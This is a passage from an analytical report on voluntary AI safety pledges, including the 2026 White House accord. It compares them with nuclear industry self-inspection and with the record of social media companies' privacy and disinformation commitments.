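Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised them before. OpenAI, for example, had made its safety and security committee an independent board committee in September 2024. For a company like this, the accord mainly adds an auditor, and perhaps a clearer line of reporting between the auditor and the directors.

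### What "morally binding" means

The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. The companies and Trump left open the possibility of stronger measures. According to the accord, it may "over time" make sense to turn its steps into laws and regulations. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start".

A moral obligation can still have some force. Six chief executives or presidents put their names next to the president's on a short public document, and any of them would find it awkward to announce that their company had decided against an audit. Carrying out the audit badly would be less awkward. Some experts complained to Rugaber and colleagues that the accord's language was vague and broad, which makes it harder to shame a company for a breach.

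Trump's remarks were ambiguous about outside scrutiny. On the day he signed a document that provides for independent auditors, he told reporters the models were so complex that it was very hard for someone to come in and get into them. He discussed enforcement against people who use the models for harm, and said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch them. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for misleading the public.

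The president also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Gold (2026) reported in mid-October, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that the administration's AI task force had formally adopted its charter. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force.

### The deadlines agreed in December

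The accord contained no deadlines. The task force agreed some with the six companies at a meeting, and the White House published the results on one of its X accounts on 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

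These deadlines make the accord much more credible because each company now has one it could fail to meet, but some deadlines work better than others.

The roadmap is the easiest commitment to check, because the companies have promised to announce it. On 1 January anyone can check whether six roadmaps have been published. A company could still publish two pages of generalities and claim to have met the deadline, and a timeline that runs to 2030 would also count.

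The promise to hire an auditor is harder to check, because the list neither names the auditors nor obliges the companies to name them. A company could sign a contract on the last day of the year and not say which firm it hired. More importantly, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore keep every promise on the list and still have no completed audit by the summer of 2027, or later. There are good reasons not to rush an audit of a kind that few organisations have ever carried out, but a date for a first report would have given outsiders something to wait for.

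The order of the dates is odd too. The companies are to hire auditors in December but have minimum standards for the controls only at the end of January. An auditor needs criteria to judge against, so for the first month it may have little to examine except drafts. It could help improve the standards before the company adopts them, but it would later be assessing its own advice. Because the standards are internal, two companies could both pass their audits even though one has much lower standards than the other, unless the six companies agree on common ones. Who should be allowed to do the audits, and with what access, is also disputed.

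Setting up the new internal team is probably the easiest commitment for the companies to meet, since all the leading developers already have staff who work on safety. A team to check other staff's work, as the accord describes, would be new, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether a company has created one or renamed an existing group.

The board meeting has the softest wording. A company that only aims to hold the meeting does not break its word by holding it late. Yet the meeting matters a great deal to the design, because the directors are supposed to make the company act on the auditor's findings. Their independence will also vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so directors who press him on safety depend on him for their seats.

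### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the White House published its dates, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the Dumfries House Principles, a much looser document. He had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organiser of private meetings on public affairs, then ran the confidential discussions that produced the ten principles. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists their main themes: AI should serve humans and the environment, humans should remain accountable, and developers should show "prudence at the frontier". People should also use AI to create opportunities in work and education, and share its benefits and burdens fairly. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should keep responsibility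 for the most consequential decisions.

The contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, so the two large American companies missing from the White House accord took part this time. But taking part committed them to very little. According to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism.

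The Ditchley Foundation presents the principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It would therefore be unfair to judge them as a failed version of the accord. Companies, governments and charities can agree on values before they agree on rules, and the values may shape the rules later. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to turn the principles into practice, including by being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. The principles leave that work undone, and by the tests used for the other pledges they are hardly a commitment at all.

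### What changed between 2022 and 2026

| Pledge | Signatories | Most specific duty | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 joint statement | Cohere, OpenAI, AI21 Labs | Publish usage guidelines that forbid material harm | None | Nobody named | None |
| 2023 White House commitments | Seven companies at first, later sixteen | Publish a report on each significant new model within the scope | No date, though the duty arises with each release | Nobody named, though outside testers take part in red-teaming | None |
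| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, later more | Publish thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below them | February 2025 for the safety framework | The company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | None |
| 2026 White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI (SpaceX) | Hire an independent external auditor | 31 December 2026 to hire, no date to finish | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | None |
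| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No list | None; the principles state values | None | Nobody named | None |

The companies have become more precise about dates and about who does what. In 2022 they recommended that developers evaluate their models, but did not say who should do it or by when. The accord requires each company to have a specified kind of internal body and a specified kind of external one, both reporting to directors. The companies have also become more specific about the dangers. The 2022 statement dealt mostly with spam, fraud and biased answers. By 2023 the list included weapons and models that copy themselves, and by 2026 it included models that break into other people's computers, which had already happened by then.

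The pledges have made much less progress on how safe a model has to be. None contains a test that every signatory must run or a score that a model must reach. The Seoul commitments come closest, but under them each company sets its own threshold. Promises to inform the public have not grown steadily either. In 2023 the companies promised a report on each major model, and in Seoul they promised a published framework. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the board, and none of the dated steps requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

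Later commitments have also dropped some subjects. The 2022 statement included advice on the treatment of people who label data, which is absent from both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments. The accord's four layers cover what a model can do and whether the company has it under control, but not bias or the marking of AI-generated images.

The pledges do accumulate, however, because signing a new one does not cancel the old ones. All six signatories of the accord also promised in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds. Until now, each company has judged for itself whether it was keeping that promise. An auditor hired under the accord could check this by examining how the company tested a model and whether the results justified its release. The accord does not require such a check, and the companies could first say whether they will ask for one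 in the roadmaps due at the end of December.

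## The case for letting developers govern themselves

Supporters of self-regulation mainly argue that developers know their models best, that companies can change a promise faster than a legislature can change a law, that good practice spreads from leading developers to the rest, and that legislators can later copy what has worked. Their best precedent is the American nuclear power industry, which began inspecting itself after an accident in 1979 and became considerably safer.

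### Developers know the systems best

Three months before the 2022 joint statement, OpenAI wrote that deploying models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. For example, it had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, which made long texts look like the main danger. After a pilot study with a few customers, OpenAI came to think short posts might be the greater risk, because they can draw attention to misleading material that already exists. A legislator writing a rule in 2020 would have had the same research and might well have put the cap into law.

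Developers also have the staff and computing power needed to test models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wrote that most of the funding would probably have to come from industry, since it would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

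The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the same constraint on the government's side. A federal check before release would be only as strong as CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, and CAISI would need the people and tools to keep up with every new model. But the institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

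Expertise is a good reason to have developers help write the rules and design the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether they have passed. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to the September 2026 accord on these grounds, arguing in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer that knows its model well also knows which tests the model is likely to fail, and could leave those out.

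### Promises are quicker to write and revise than laws

In December 2024 a House of Representatives task force published a long report on how Congress should approach AI. Less than two years later, Duball reports, House Speaker Mike Johnson told journalists that advances in the technology had helped make the report's proposals "obsolete". Congress had still not agreed on a law. By comparison, six companies signed the accord 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, which The Straits Times reported he did on 12 September 2026.

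In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the 2023 commitments, several interviewees called the commitments a good first step because they offered more speed and flexibility than legislation. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) similarly cites the evolving science as the reason for companies to keep the right to change their methods. The science has since changed a great deal. A law based on the concerns of June 2022 would have covered spam, fraud and biased answers, but probably not models that break into other people's computers.

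However, a company can weaken a promise as quickly as it can improve one. OpenAI stopped reviewing customers' applications within nine months of recommending such reviews to others, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Both companies gave reasons and may have been right, but neither needed outside approval. Flexibility also helps only if companies use it. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs expected their joint statement to change significantly, but four years later OpenAI was still displaying the original. The argument that companies can adapt faster than the law is strongest against detailed statutes, because a legislature can instead set a general duty and let an agency update the details.

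### Good practice spreads from leaders to followers

In 2021 Alex Tamkin, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic called for norms on deploying language models. In a passage quoted in Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), they wrote that developers on the cutting edge had a unique ability and responsibility to set norms "that others may follow". Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs had a similar ambition. Their *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* (2022) describes the publication of their principles as a first step in "collaboratively guiding" safer development.

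Safety frameworks are the best evidence that a voluntary practice can spread from one developer to others. Eight months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A company writing its first could borrow the structure of Anthropic's and choose its own thresholds, which is much less work than starting from nothing. But the British and South Korean governments organised the summit where the companies made that promise, and it is hard to say how far the practice would have spread without them.

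Competitors who agree on how to release their products also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids companies to collude. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought that the White House's 2023 support for sharing safety information might ease this worry. At the signing of the 2026 accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that developers were "moving together as one". Supporters of common norms would welcome such unity, but it might raise antitrust concerns.

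In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that nobody disputed the need for guardrails, and that the disagreement was over who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

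Cohere helped write the 2022 statement, but four years later it was objecting to larger companies setting norms. Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but his objection has merit. A rule that requires months of expensive testing would cost Google a much smaller share of its revenue than it would cost Cohere. The rule might still be good, but the largest developers should not be the only ones to write it.

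### Legislators can copy what works

Some of the people who spoke to Transformer also valued the 2023 commitments as prototypes that let policymakers see how a possible rule works in practice before imposing it. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president for public policy at Amazon, said the commitments had served as "a foundation" for work with policymakers and governments around the world. Legislators have since drawn on safety frameworks too. At the White House in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg likewise said the accord was not the only thing the companies would ever do.

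Ee and O'Brien were less sure in 2023. They wrote that the commitments might become either a building block for regulation or a "blocker" to it, since it was unclear how forceful they would be without new legislation. A pledge can make a law seem less urgent, and Trump, who brokered the accord, continues to oppose federal legislation. Legislators can also learn from a trial only if they see the results, and the accord lets companies keep their auditors' findings private. Congress might therefore learn little more than that audits are possible.

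The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, gave the accord qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

State law is probably one of them. Four days earlier, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a comment on a framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, provided that a single statute overrode state laws. He called a patchwork of different rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The accord leaves that patchwork in place, so a developer that hires an auditor under it must still comply with California's SB 53 and, from January, New York's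 RAISE Act. Londono can therefore support voluntary promises and still want a federal law, as long as that law replaces the states' rules.

### Whether a pledge adds anything

A common objection to all four arguments is that companies only promise what they already do. OpenAI, for example, was already using many of the methods in the 2022 joint statement when it recommended them to others. Some signatories of the 2026 accord already had a version of its controls before they signed. If a company would have run a test anyway, promising to run it doesn't immediately make anyone safer.

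Defenders reply that a written promise matters later, when the company would like to stop doing what it promised. Suppose a developer tests every model for its ability to help with biological weapons but has never told anyone. Under pressure to launch, it skips the test, and nobody outside notices. If it had publicly promised to run the test, a journalist could ask for the result, and an employee who objected to skipping it could cite the promise.

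The companies also promised in 2023 to test models for self-replication. When Transformer asked Meta about this a year later, the company acknowledged that it did not specifically test for it. Meta added that it did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign of the same ability. Without the written promise, Transformer would have had little reason to ask, and Meta could more easily have declined to answer.

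This is a good reply when the promise is specific, but it does not help much with the 2022 statement, which was loose enough for OpenAI to stop reviewing applications without violating it. A pledge can also require changes from the least careful signatory even if it only describes what the most careful one already does.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation, to inspect their plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, describes how poor safety practices were before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards.

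Rees took his title from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told fellow chief executives that each plant owner was "a hostage of every other licensee". The public could get its electricity from coal or gas, so one more accident might close every nuclear plant in the country. Good operators therefore had a strong interest in how the worst ones behaved. They also hoped policing themselves would spare them stricter regulation.

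INPO sends a team of about twenty people to each site roughly every two years. Some are permanent INPO staff, and the rest are on loan from other utilities. They spend about two weeks watching the plant's staff work and examining equipment, training and management. The reviewers on loan run similar plants, so they know where problems tend to go unnoticed, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010, according to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012).

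The inspectors grade each plant from one, the best, to five. Once a year the chief executives meet in private, and INPO's president shows them everyone's grades by name. One executive quoted by Rees said the experience "hits you right between the eyeballs". He called the method "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because chief executives are proud and hate to look worse than their peers.

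At first INPO also sent its written reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found that the inspectors were "pulling their punches", because the chief executives worried about what such reports could do to them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, thought the change made discussions more candid. INPO still does not show the grades to the public, including people who live near the plants.

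Plants face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. An insurer that the utilities own together sees the grades and charges the best plants lower premiums. Devanney, a writer on nuclear power, notes that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant outside it would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, the plants also in effect insure one another against a serious accident.

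The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can shut a plant down, backs up this system. Its importance became clear at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO inspected again, wrote stern letters and met the company's executives in private, but the problems continued, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to close. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts assembled by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 the company's board pushed its top managers into early retirement.

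INPO had been complaining for years, but the managers lost their jobs only after the government closed the plant. The panel's criticism did help to remove them, so INPO's admirers are partly right to tell this story as proof of its power.

Taylor and Wolak report that American nuclear plants produced less than half their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, while unplanned shutdowns became rarer. INPO cannot take all the credit, since over the same years the NRC changed its methods, larger and more experienced companies took over many plants, and owners gained financial reasons to keep them running reliably. Ellis himself called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015).

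### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

AI developers have some advantages over the utilities. INPO had to get 26 companies to comply, whereas only about five or six develop frontier models, and their chief executives already know each other. The developers could also easily pay for a similar body, since INPO's 2010 budget was about $99 million, a trivial sum for Google or Nvidia.

AI developers are much less convinced than the nuclear utilities were that they share one another's fate. The utilities agreed that they faced a crisis, but AI leaders have disagreed. When Amodei called for slower AI development, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him, but Huang called the alarming predictions irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Two weeks later Huang and Amodei both signed the accord. The break-in at Hugging Face frightened many people, but it did not threaten to close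 the whole AI industry the way Three Mile Island threatened nuclear power. After an accident at one AI company, customers might move to another.

Taylor and Wolak use this difference to explain why banks did not police each other before the 2008 financial crisis. Because people regard finance as essential to the economy, a disaster at one bank does not put all the others out of business. As companies and governments come to depend on language models, AI developers may end up in the same position.

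The utilities also had little to gain from taking risks, because most served separate regions and regulators set their prices. Taylor and Wolak worried about what would happen as more plants sold power on open markets. In the summer of 2011, the price in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. An owner who closed a plant for a safety check during those hours would have given up almost $3,000 for each megawatt-hour it didn't produce. AI developers similarly give up revenue whenever they delay a model that is ready to sell.

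Peer inspection would be difficult too. Ellis doubted that other industries could copy INPO, partly because nuclear plants use essentially identical technology and have no trade secrets to protect from each other. OpenAI would be unlikely to let Google engineers spend two weeks watching it train a model. The accord's external auditors avoid this problem if they do not work for a rival, but they may know less than a rival's engineers about where to look.

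AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear insurers either. A lender or insurer could charge a company more after a bad audit, but it would first need to see the audit and estimate what an accident might cost. Anthropic told prospective investors in September 2026 that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots. An insurer would have trouble pricing that risk. The Institute for Security and Technology believes liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other obligations consequences, but that it is also the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

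The largest gap is that no regulator like the NRC backs the accord. In 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 employees, a budget of $1 billion and the power to close a plant. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Even FINRA, the model for the developers' proposed body, answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

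Several developers accept part of this. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulation in the summer of 2026. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the government's role. Developers could adopt some of INPO's methods without waiting for Congress. For example, the six companies in the accord could have their auditors use the same grades and show the results to all six chief executives once a year. If one company ignored a bad grade, as Philadelphia Electric's managers ignored INPO, the other five could embarrass it but could not make it withdraw a model.

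## The case against, from the record of social media platforms

Critics of self-regulation can point to social media, a closer precedent for AI than nuclear power. For more than a decade, social media companies promised to protect users' privacy, fight disinformation and accept outside scrutiny, with mixed results at best. Google and Meta (Facebook until 2021), both AI developers, made many of these promises. Elon Musk, who signed the September 2026 accord for xAI, owned Twitter when it withdrew from one of them.

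### Facebook's privacy promises

On 29 November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook had agreed to settle charges of deceiving its users. The agency alleged that when users limited information to "Friends Only", apps their friends had installed could still collect it. It also alleged that Facebook had shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to, and had left photos accessible after users deleted their accounts. Facebook claimed that its "Verified Apps" programme certified the security of apps, but the FTC alleged that it did not.

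No law required Facebook to offer a "Friends Only" setting. But American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the FTC could act once Facebook had described the setting misleadingly. Facebook agreed to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, to get users' consent before overriding their settings, and to have independent auditors examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. When the FTC finalised the order in August 2012, Commissioner Rosch dissented, partly because Facebook had expressly denied liability.

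According to the FTC (2019), Facebook was misleading users again four months after the order became final. It removed a warning from its main privacy page that friends' apps could collect users' information, but went on sharing the information. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends, but it told developers of existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that the sharing went on until at least June 2018, and that Facebook often considered whether it profited from its relationship with a developer when deciding whether to enforce its rules against them.

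The best-known abuse of this access, which newspapers exposed in March 2018, involved Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that advised political campaigns. Aleksandr Kogan, an app developer who worked with the firm, had used a personality quiz to collect data about the people who took it and about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the firm might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. The FTC brought a separate case against Kogan, the firm and its former chief executive for deceiving users. But Facebook had chosen to give developers this access and, the FTC alleged, generally did not screen them first.

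On 24 July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay a $5 billion penalty, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty but only about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too lenient.

Much like the White House accord, the 2019 order provides for compliance officers inside the company, an outside assessor and an independent committee of the board. But it adds conditions that the accord lacks. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what managers say. Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and he risks civil and criminal penalties if the certification is false.

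The FTC had good reason to want a more independent assessor, because outside auditors were already examining Facebook's privacy programme while, by the agency's account, the company was deceiving its users. The case suggests that the auditors the accord requires will achieve little if they depend on the companies for evidence.

### The European code on disinformation

On 16 October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. The code had 15 commitments on subjects such as political advertising, fake accounts and data for researchers, and each company chose which to accept. Foo (2020) reported for Reuters that the companies had signed to try to avoid heavier regulation.

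The code led the main platforms to label political advertisements before the 2019 European elections and put them in publicly searchable libraries, which they had never done in the EU before. Facebook's library showed about 444,000 political advertisements between March and September 2019, worth around €31.5 million. In *Cracking the Code*, Colliver (2020) credited the code with progress on political advertising but found that its self-regulatory design had badly limited its effect.

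The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) reports that the companies had agreed to report on the effectiveness of their policies, but had not agreed on what to measure. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts worldwide in the first three months of 2019, but nobody could use a global figure to judge how well it was protecting voters in any one European country. The platforms had also committed to work out a definition of "issue-based advertising", meaning paid messages on subjects such as health or the economy, but only Facebook produced one.

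The companies had also promised to choose an objective outside organisation to review their annual reports, but they never managed to engage one. The only penalty for breaking the code was expulsion, which would have required the signatories to expel one of their own. Researchers also said the platforms provided data in an "episodic and arbitrary" way.

EUbusiness' *Brussels mulls regulatory action against fake news* (2020) quoted Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying, "The time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures." In 2022, the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation agreed a stronger version, with 44 commitments broken down into 128 measures and detailed reporting indicators. The EU also passed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

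Twitter had accepted the stronger code before Musk bought the company in late 2022. In early 2023 it was the only major platform that failed to file a complete report, and that May it left the code, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied, "You can run but you can't hide," meaning that the DSA would still apply to Twitter. But neither he nor the other signatories could make it stay in the code.

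The companies that stayed in the code also cut their commitments. In January 2025, as the Commission prepared to bring the code under the DSA, the platforms published new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared these with the 2022 lists and found a 31% cut, from an average of 77 measures per service to 53. Many of the remaining measures were about running the code rather than fighting disinformation. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, went from 99 measures to 47, TikTok from 114 to 72, and Facebook from 112 to 96. Google's search engine and YouTube dropped every measure on fact-checking. All the platforms withdrew from a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would help researchers get data.

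The companies dropped these promises just before auditors were due to check them, which raises the suspicion that they never meant to keep them. LinkedIn gave up fact-checking measures as disproportionate to its risks, although it had rated election misinformation a high risk in its own risk assessment. But a company that meant its promises may also want to rewrite a loose one before it has legal consequences. LinkedIn reasonably complained that auditors would struggle with terms such as "media literacy" and "critical thinking". That argument is less convincing for the many measures that came with specific indicators.

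On 1 July 2025 the code became part of the DSA's co-regulation. Joining is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check each year whether platforms keep the commitments they have accepted. Regulators also use the code as a benchmark when they decide whether a platform is obeying the law. Democracy Reporting International explains that a platform that rejects a measure must show that its alternative works at least as well.

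It is too early to say how much this has changed. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) announced the first reports under the new system in March 2026, covering the second half of 2025. The Commission describes the code as an effective tool against disinformation, but fact-checkers are less impressed. Their European network, EFCSN, complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms had abandoned commitments they had ignored for years, while still presenting themselves as signatories. *Accountability in name only* (2026), based partly on a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that fact-checkers still had little idea how their work influenced the platforms' decisions.

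### The Oversight Board and the Global Network Initiative

Facebook, now Meta, announced in 2018 that it would create an independent body to review its decisions about what people may post. The Oversight Board, whose members include lawyers and human rights experts from around the world, took its first cases in October 2020. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, and if it dislikes a decision, it cannot take back money already committed.

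The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore or remove an individual post. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but need not accept. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has obeyed every order and implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Board members have said elsewhere that this figure includes recommendations Meta adopted only in part, and the Board has an obvious interest in showing that it matters. Some effects are measurable, though. After the Board persuaded Meta to allow a protest slogan against Iran's supreme leader, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the accounts it tracked.

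The Board has much less influence over Meta's larger decisions. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on what people may post. The Board could not reverse these changes. It objected publicly that Meta had announced them hastily and with no sign of having considered their effect on human rights (Milmo, 2025, *Meta's moderation changes were too hasty, oversight board says*).

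After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop public measures of how well it protects elections. In October 2026 the Board said that Meta still had none that showed how effective its enforcement was or where it fell short (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta tends to publish totals instead, such as the number of accounts removed, much as the platforms did under the European code. The Board was responding to two recent failures. Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election.

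The Board is now looking for a role beyond Meta. Its co-chair, Carozza (2026), wrote in *What We're Working on Next* that the Board would do more on AI and help the wider technology industry. The Board had hoped that other platforms would set up similar bodies or join it, but none has.

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Facebook joined in 2013. GNI covers how companies respond when governments want them to censor users or hand over data. Member companies agree to let independent assessors examine how they handle such demands, and GNI's board judges whether each company is making a good-faith effort to follow GNI's principles. The board can end a company's membership, but it cannot fine the company or order it to refuse a government's demand.

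Much of the assessment is confidential, so the public has to rely largely on the board's verdict. The law can also limit what members tell each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned in 2013 after revelations about American surveillance, because secrecy orders kept the companies from speaking openly about what the government was forcing them to do.

GNI now also works on AI. In October 2026 a project it helps lead published an open letter on human rights in AI governance, signed by 84 academics, organisations and experts. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, GNI's director, Pielemeier (2026), compared the letter with three other recent ones and regretted how little their organisers had coordinated. His complaint also applies to GNI's own position, because outside groups offer AI developers a great deal of advice but have very little power over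 them.

### From platforms to AI

David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. By the time he testified to a United States Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, his former teams no longer existed. "Voluntary self-regulation is a myth," he told the senators (Harris, 2024, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*). He called the 2023 White House commitments positive but insufficient steps.

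His main example is a promise that Facebook apparently tried to keep. In 2018 it set out to make time on the site "time well spent" by showing fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok supplied the videos instead, and Facebook and Instagram later had to promote short videos of their own to win back users. This is better evidence that competition can make a company abandon a well-meant promise than that Facebook was insincere.

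Harris also argued that AI companies "don't even trust themselves", since most of their chief executives were calling for regulation, though a chief executive may trust his own company and want rules for its competitors. Harris had seen legislators try to write such rules, and he warned that lobbyists for large technology companies come in at the last minute and change every "shall" in a bill to "may", which makes the law voluntary. He wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for their products and to require hard-to-remove labels in AI-generated content.

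The AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the power of technology companies, had made a broader case a year earlier. On 10 August 2023, three weeks after the White House commitments, it published a framework called *Zero Trust AI Governance* with two other campaign groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every user instead of assuming that anyone inside it is safe. The groups wrote that "blind trust" in the companies' benevolence was "not an option".

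They also accused the companies of having "slashed AI ethics teams" and "ignored internal alarms", as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*. A month later, Accountable Tech's *Broken Promises Report* reminded senators that companies then being praised for their AI pledges had repeatedly broken earlier ones.

The three groups proposed that governments enforce existing laws vigorously, write simple rules with clear limits, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful. Outsiders usually have to find evidence of harm that the company holds, and the last proposal would shift the burden of proof to the company. It is also the hardest to apply, because no developer could prove that a model able to answer almost any question will never harm anyone. A regulator would have to decide how much proof is enough,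 and the developers would know more about that than the regulator.

Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, did not find AI companies' calls for regulation reassuring. She pointed out that OpenAI tended to ask for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which would exclude everything it was already selling.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of the Oversight Board, used the platforms' record in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* to argue for better self-regulation alongside legislation. They proposed that AI developers set up outside bodies with irrevocable funding, members the company cannot easily remove, and the power to make some binding decisions. These bodies would publish the reasons for their decisions and judge the company by standards it could not change for its own convenience.

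Yoshino and Lemos compared Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust with Meta's Oversight Board. The trust appoints a majority of Anthropic's directors, which is more power than the Oversight Board has over Meta's management. But in July 2026 the trust's governing agreement was not public, its trustees served terms of only one year, and shareholders could override it in ways that few people understood. Anthropic disclosed more about the trust when it filed to sell shares to the public that October. Even so, appointing directors is a different job from publishing decisions about particular models, and Anthropic has no body that does the latter.

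### What AI developers share with the platforms

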